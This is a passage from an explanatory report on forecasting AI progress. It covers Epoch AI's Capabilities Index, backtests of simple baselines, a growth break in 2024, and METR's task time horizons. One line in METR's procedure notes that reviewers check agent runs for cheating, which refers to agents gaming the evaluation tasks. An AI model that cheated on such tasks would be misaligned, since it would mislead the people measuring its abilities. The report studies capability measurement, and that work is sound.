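On a test with four answer options, a score of 40 percent becomes (40 – 25)/75 = 20 percent. Its logit is then –1.39, compared with –0.41 for the raw score.

### How human forecasters did

Professional forecasters of benchmark scores can miss by nearly as much as a flat baseline. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores a year ahead. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the start was about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1 percent and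 the actual score was 67.5 percent.

Repeating the starting score on MATH would have missed by about 43 points, and the forecasters missed by 38. In logits, they expected a gain of about 0.7, and the actual gain was 2.6. A drift forecast makes the same error when scores are still low, because recent gains are small in percentage points and are a poor guide to later gains.

The latest scored forecasts did better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later scored the forecasts with the survey's organisers, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

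While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares answers from before and after the announcement. The median forecast from earlier respondents for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, and later respondents gave much higher figures. Some of the survey's accuracy on benchmarks may therefore come from people who answered after seeing o3's score.

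### How the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because, as Epoch AI notes, most reach their ceiling within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale that has no maximum. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the one that testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

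$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three together from the whole table of scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method does not assume any trend over time.

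Benchmarks of different difficulty make it possible to compare the weakest models with the strongest. Suppose two tests have slopes of 0.2 and difficulties of 130 and 150. On the easier test, a model at 150 scores 98.2 percent and a model at 160 scores 99.8 percent, a gap too small to measure reliably. On the harder test, the same models score 50 and 88 percent. As long as some models have taken both tests, the fit can estimate the difference in difficulty between the tests and place every model on the same scale.

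For a single benchmark, solving the formula for $C_m$ gives $C_m = D_b + \text{logit}(\text{score})/\alpha_b$. The index is in effect an average of rescaled logits, weighted toward the most informative benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, where a benchmark separates models best, to enter the current index.

The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model's expected score climbs from 20 to 80 percent over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same climb takes about 35 points. If the best ECI rises by 14 points a year, the climb takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

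The zero and unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 150.

### A backtest on each year's best score

Because the ECI has no ceiling, a forecaster can apply the simple baselines to it directly. In Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025, the best score at the end of each year was 118.6 in 2022 (GPT-3.5), 125.8 in 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 154.0 in 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). An extended part of the table gives 109.0 for 2021, with a range of 89 to 116.

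The 2026 forecasts below use Epoch AI's later table, in which the best scores for 2023 to 2025 are 126.2, 142.7 and 155.1. The 2026 outcome is 174, the score that *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Errors are in brackets.

| Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year average | 117.8 (+24.5) | 128.9 (+25.1) | 141.3 (+32.7) | 27.7 |
| Last value | 125.8 (+16.5) | 142.3 (+11.7) | 155.1 (+18.9) | 16.0 |
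| Drift, $m = 1$ | 133.0 (+9.3) | 158.8 (–4.8) | 167.5 (+6.5) | 7.1 |
| Drift, $m = 2$ | 134.2 (+8.1) | 154.1 (–0.1) | 169.5 (+4.5) | 5.3 |
| *Actual* | *142.3* | *154.0* | *174* | |

The three-year average misses by about two years of growth each time, as the lag formula implies for a three-year window and a one-year horizon. The drift forecasts are much closer, but three forecasts are too few to show whether a one-year or two-year window is better.

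The almost exact forecast for 2025 depended heavily on lucky timing. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had waited three weeks, the best score for 2024 would have been 136.4, and two-year drift would have predicted 145.3 for 2025, almost 9 points too low. Records rise only when a company releases a model, so a yearly reading can be current one year and months old the next.

All the drift forecasts for 2026 were already too low before the year ended. The two-year forecast implied a score of about 167.5 by early November, which was 6.5 points too low. Most of the excess came after June 2026. The best score rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, close to the earlier trend, and another 11.5 points in the next five months.

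Traders expected something like this. In spring 2026, the odds on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, several points above either drift forecast.

### Revisions to the index

Comparing ECI scores published at different times is risky because Epoch AI refits the index as results come in. Epoch warns that a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch's later table lists them as 161.6 and 162.5.

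Adding models to the table can change a year's best score, as can refitting the index. In the later table, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, but the best score for 2025 rose because the table now included GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Aigazine, Epoch has also stopped scoring settings such as reasoning modes separately and now takes each model's strongest result.

These revisions range from one to three points. They are small compared with the flat forecasts' errors but could account for part of the 4.5-point miss in 2026. With the older table, the two-year drift forecast is 168.1 instead of 169.5. The best models' scores are also uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Forecasters should take all the scores from one version of the table and, if a forecast will be graded later, specify how to handle revisions. The Manifold market, for example, uses Epoch's latest official scores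 at the end of the year and allows an adjustment if what the scores mean changes.

The backtest has a related weakness in its early years. Epoch launched the index in 2025, so no ECI scores were available at the end of 2023. The scores for those years come from a fit that includes later models and benchmarks.

### The change in growth in 2024

The forecasts for 2024 were too low because growth had sped up. Epoch looked for the change in 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, and growth rose from 8.3 points a year before it to 15.5 afterwards.

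| | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two-line model fits better than a single line even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The evidence favours it by a factor of 13.5 on one standard criterion and 5.7 on a stricter one. Both figures are probably too high, because they treat the break date as one ordinary parameter even though it was chosen by searching thousands of dates. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better in 90 percent of samples on the first criterion and about 80 percent on the second. A speed-up is therefore likely, but its date is uncertain by 17 months.

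The forecast for 2025 was good because two errors cancelled. At the end of 2024, only about nine months of the two-year window came after the break, so by the recovery formula for a growth change, the forecast should have been 4 or 5 points too low. But the best score gained only 11.7 points in 2025, less than the new trend of 15.5.

Epoch later analyzed the same change by separating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024. Among other models, it had risen by 6 points a year. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, also started higher, scoring 136.6 when the previous record was 130.0.

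On this account, the series had a level shift as well as a change in growth, and the 6.6-point jump adds 3.3 points a year to any two-year drift window that includes September 2024. Keeping the jump in the window gives a better forecast if such jumps recur, but it should be removed if the arrival of reasoning models was a single event. Forecasters in October 2024 could not have told which was true from six weeks of data.

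### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch tested whether the acceleration appeared in other measures and which curve would have predicted it best. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant |
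| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises, at a pace set by $p$ |
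| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch ran a backtest with a recursive window, which it calls an expanding window. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The main score was the RMSE for models released within six months of the last data point, a horizon Epoch chose in advance. Epoch also scored forecasts for the next release alone and for horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months.

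Epoch repeated the exercise with four versions of the data, because a fit that counts every record gives more weight to months when companies publish many small upgrades. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values. One held the best score flat until the next record, and the other drew a line between records.

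Growth had accelerated on three of the four measures, compared with a straight line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across those three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves with steadily rising growth did nearly as well, but they imply very different scores a few years ahead, and a six-month test can hardly distinguish them. The report came less than two years after June 2024, so there is room for only three non-overlapping six-month periods. Epoch also knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, whereas a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

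Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line forecast it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Epoch cautions that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. A growth rate averaged from the ECI is safest for forecasting progress on the kinds of tasks the ECI includes.

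### A further speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found signs of another acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, using internal data that included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

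METR's rough overall estimate was that AI was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The comparison period begins a month before Epoch's break date, so this speed-up would come on top of the one in 2024. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with wide uncertainty.

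Infobae also lists METR's reservations about the figure. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses it as a baseline. The figure also depends on which models are included, and Anthropic's own estimate without the newest unreleased ones was 1.7. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement that rests on it.

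The ratio can't be applied directly to Epoch's index. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and too few results connect the two data sets for the scores to be comparable. The public index's rise to 174 supports the same conclusion, but Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no change in the growth rate before or after it.

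A forecaster who accepts the estimate still has to choose a window. Suppose growth was $g$ a year until October 2025 and $1.9g$ a year after that. A two-year drift forecast made in October 2026 averages the two rates and predicts a gain of $1.45g$ over the next year. If the faster pace lasts, that forecast is 24 percent too low, or between 17 and 32 percent too low across METR's interval, while a one-year forecast is exactly right. If growth falls back to $g$, the two-year forecast is 45 percent too high and the one-year forecast is 90 percent too high. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the following twelve months, though it was not confident in that assessment either.

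### Whether index points are equal units

All these averages assume that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so moving from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as moving from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this equality comes from the model's assumptions and that Epoch has not measured it.

Lewis's objection begins with the logistic curve that converts scores into capability. On that curve, the step from 50 to 73 percent is as large as the step from 88 to 95 percent. On the cumulative normal distribution, another common choice, the second step would be 80 percent as large as the first. Lewis writes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. He considers this a minor problem for the broad trend, because the ranking of models hardly changes and the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple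 ranking.

Lewis is more worried that the formula gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Benchmark writers also aim their tests at the models of the day. If new benchmarks began to cover a wider or narrower range of ability than the method allows for, the index's slope could change while real progress stayed steady. Lewis suggests that such an artefact could explain why the ECI and METR's time horizons both accelerated in 2024, but he does not demonstrate that it did. The acceleration would disappear entirely only if a point gained after April 2024 were worth about half as much as one gained before.

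The last-value forecast repeats the latest score, so it is the same on any scale that keeps the models in order, but averages and drift forecasts can change with the scale. Epoch observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Suppose a forecaster cares about a quantity that doubles every 5 points and averages that quantity instead of the index. The table converts the resulting forecasts for 2025 back into ECI points.

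| Forecast for 2025 | Averaging ECI points | Averaging a quantity that doubles every 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year average | 128.9 | 135.3 |
| Last value | 142.3 | 142.3 |
| Drift, $m = 2$ | 154.1 | 145.1 |
| *Actual* | *154.0* | *154.0* |

The drift forecast goes from almost exact to 9 points too low on the same data. Its accuracy in ECI points is some evidence that the scale suits linear extrapolation, but it does not establish that each point represents an equal gain in ability.

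A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by converting the forecast back into a benchmark score, which has a definite meaning. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, the two-year drift forecast of 169.5 for 2026 implies a score of 71 percent, and an index of 174 implies 86 percent. The forecaster can then check the prediction against models' answers to the benchmark's questions, without having to interpret index points.

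## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR rates AI models by their task time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Unlike a point on the ECI, an hour of human work has meaning outside the measure. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so forecasters usually extrapolate them with a doubling time. Their forecasts depend mostly on which years they use to estimate it.

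METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
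3. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, and $H$ is the task time horizon, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\ln H - \ln t)$$

With $H = 320$ and $\beta = 1$, a model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 320-minute task, an 80 percent chance on an 80-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a 1,280-minute task. The measure describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

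### Three windows, three forecasts

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete (TH1.1), based on 228 tasks. The longest estimate was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. METR reported doubling times for three periods, each from a line fitted to the logarithms of the estimates. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of past growth, so the three doubling times differ only in the period they cover.

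| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast 12 months after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 93 hours |

Forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of nearly 5 after one year and 23 after two. Flat baselines are much lower, at 5.3 hours for the last value and 3.6 hours for the average of the last three records in the release (121, 214 and 320 minutes).

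Most of the difference between 37 and 93 hours comes from whether the window includes 2023, when task lengths hardly grew. METR puts the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A forecaster choosing between a window that starts in 2023 and one that starts in 2024 is largely deciding whether to expect another such pause.

Later measurements give a partial test of the forecasts. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reports about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares these results with forecasts that start from Opus 4.5's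 320 minutes.

| Months after Opus 4.5 | 2019–2025 window | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| 4.5 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 9 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours | about 16 hours |
| 12 (best public model, new tasks) | 19 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours | up to 27 hours |

All three forecasts for Opus 4.6 fall inside its interval, so that estimate doesn't show which window works best. The shortest window was the most accurate for Mythos Preview, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the January tasks. By November, the shortest window's forecast was more than three times too high, and the result fell between the other two forecasts.

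The set of tasks had changed by then, so the November result is not a clean test of any window. METR's two November figures are also inconsistent with the January starting point. Doubling every 3.6 months from 320 minutes would give 54 hours after a year, twice the reported length. The new tasks may give shorter estimates for the same model, or the 3.6-month trend may not describe those twelve months. A fair test would start from Opus 4.5's score on the new tasks.

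### Cotra's two forecasts

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made a forecast in January 2026 and abandoned it within two months. On 14 January the record task length was about five hours, and the growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

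On METR's older task set, which was in use when she made her forecast, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes. Extending that figure to the end of December gives 20 hours at the growth rate of the whole record, 26 hours at the rate since 2023 and 62 hours at the rate since 2024. Her median was close to the 26-hour forecast, and the 62-hour forecast was well above her 80th percentile.

On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 12 hours by early March, after METR corrected a statistical mistake. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that she no longer thought it likely that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

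Cotra's January forecast was slow to reflect recent growth because it stayed close to a seven-year average, in which two years of faster growth count for only part of the total. She adjusted that average by about a quarter. Her March forecast was at least four times as high, after one new estimate of 12 hours with an upper bound 12 times its lower bound. She did not take the 12 hours literally, and she had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks in the task set with estimated lengths above eight hours. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

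Task lengths would have to double about every 3.5 months to grow from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December. METR reported almost exactly that rate in November. But the level it reported, up to 27 hours, is inside her January range. Another six weeks of growth at that rate would bring it to only about 35 hours. On the new tasks, the January forecast of the level looks better, and the growth rate implied in March looks about right. Both can be true only because the scale changed in between.

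A forecaster unsure how much to trust the new estimate could have moved part of the way toward it, as exponential smoothing does. Halfway between 24 and 100 hours on a logarithmic scale is 49 hours.

### Few models and wide intervals

Extrapolating from only the latest change would have given a much more extreme forecast than Cotra's revision. The rise from 320 minutes to 12 hours in two and a half months is a doubling every 65 days, which extrapolates to about 400 hours by the end of 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. The year-end forecast would have been about 46 hours with the lower estimate and about 6,000 hours with the higher one.

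The intervals widen because few tasks are hard enough to produce failures, and locating the 50 percent point on a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data still set a lower limit on its ability but barely constrain the upper limit. The longest tasks in the January set take people about 30 hours. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare several weeks for it.

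Even a three-year window leaves a wide range of forecasts. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast task length of 26 to 57 hours twelve months after Opus 4.5. The starting value adds more uncertainty than the doubling time does. The interval for Opus 4.5's task length is 170 to 729 minutes, which gives a forecast of 20 to 84 hours with the doubling time fixed at its best estimate.

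METR gave no interval for growth since 2024, but a rough one can be calculated. If models arrive at a steady rate and their errors are independent, the variance of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the cube of the window's length. A shorter window contains fewer models, and they are closer together, so each error tilts the line more. Going from three years to two multiplies the standard error by about 1.8. Applying this factor to METR's interval gives a doubling time between about 70 and 120 days and a twelve-month forecast between about 45 and 190 hours. METR's errors are not fully independent, because the models attempt the same tasks.

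The line also has few points. METR re-estimated 14 models for TH1.1, and only 11 of them were the best available when they came out. As with the ECI, one unusually early or late release near the end of a short window can noticeably change the slope.

### Real breaks and measurement breaks

A structural break in task lengths can come from changes in the models or in the measurement. TH1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. The next table shows how much TH1.1 changed forecasts made from the same model, Opus 4.5.

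| Window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, TH1.1 | 12-month forecast, old tasks | 12-month forecast, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 18 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 22 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 49 hours | 93 hours |

The revision raised the forecast from the middle window by about two thirds and nearly doubled the forecast from the shortest, although no AI model had changed. The forecast from the longest window was stable partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR attributes the change in trend to shifts in the estimates, though it also fitted the old and new trends to slightly different sets of models. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, which made the line steeper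 by lowering its start and raising its end.

When a measurement changes, forecasters usually score some models on both versions and multiply the old series by the ratio. This works if every model's score shifts by the same proportion. Here the ratios range from 0.43 to 1.55, so no single factor can join the two series, and the forecaster has to re-estimate the old models on the new tasks.

As with the chip estimates, an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirms this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of growth at the November rate. The growth rate could still be biased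 if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

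The growth rate in METR's shortest window may have been inflated because models crossed the easy stretch at its start. In TH1.1, the time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.6 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These rates rest on only three models with wide intervals, but the slower one is close to METR's latest estimate. It implies a time horizon of about 50 hours after twelve months instead of 93.

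A real speed-up around 2024 is still likely, though its size is less certain. Growth since 2024 was much faster than the long-run average on both the old and new tasks, and growth in the ECI, which uses different tests, sped up at about the same time.

### Will the recent growth last?

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete would reach about 270 hours a year later if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 98 hours if growth returned to the 2019–2025 rate.

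Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, is one reason to expect a slowdown. It began with a small share of the computing power used in training, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up much of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. In that case, the growth of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-time gain. Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely.

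The main argument for continued or faster growth is that AI now helps develop AI. METR studied Anthropic and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly for this reason. Infobae reports that METR thought its estimate could be too low if companies automate more of the research. Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised METR's team and that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the study measured a benchmark index at one company, so its ratio can't be converted directly into a doubling time for task length.

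Another of Cotra's reasons concerns the measure itself. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage larger projects by handing out the pieces and keeping careful records. Measured task lengths could then rise faster than exponentially without a matching rise in the difficulty of each piece. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a team would need instead of the time one person would need.

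Past data are little help in choosing between these cases. METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also sees no slowdown from which to fit an S-curve. These findings support using exponential growth as the baseline, but they don't rule out a later slowdown.

### Task lengths inside companies

Naam argues that both the level and the growth of METR's estimates are misleading about real work. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents. He estimates that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability index scores into METR-style task lengths were 33 and 41 times as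 high.

If real task lengths grew as fast as METR's, doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. More importantly, Naam claims that real task lengths grow more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent task length grew far less between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap was widening, though four months is a very short window.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a slightly longer period. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives these approximate task lengths.

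| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task length at 50 percent success has grown only moderately more slowly than METR's trend, but the length at 80 percent has hardly grown. The 80 percent lengths are sensitive to small changes in the data because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks the curve is based on. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 37 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent length would have fallen since March. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Supporting Naam's conclusion about growth therefore requires a longer record and success rates on short tasks.

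There is better evidence for the gap in level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves other agents, and few have tight resource limits or penalize mistakes.

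METR also warns that its human times come from people who are new to the project. A two-hour METR task is one that a new hire or contractor could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less time. Naam notes that the difference could be up to tenfold, which would explain a good part of his gap. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

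Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some hard-to-check tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters have no growth rate to average for much of the work inside companies.
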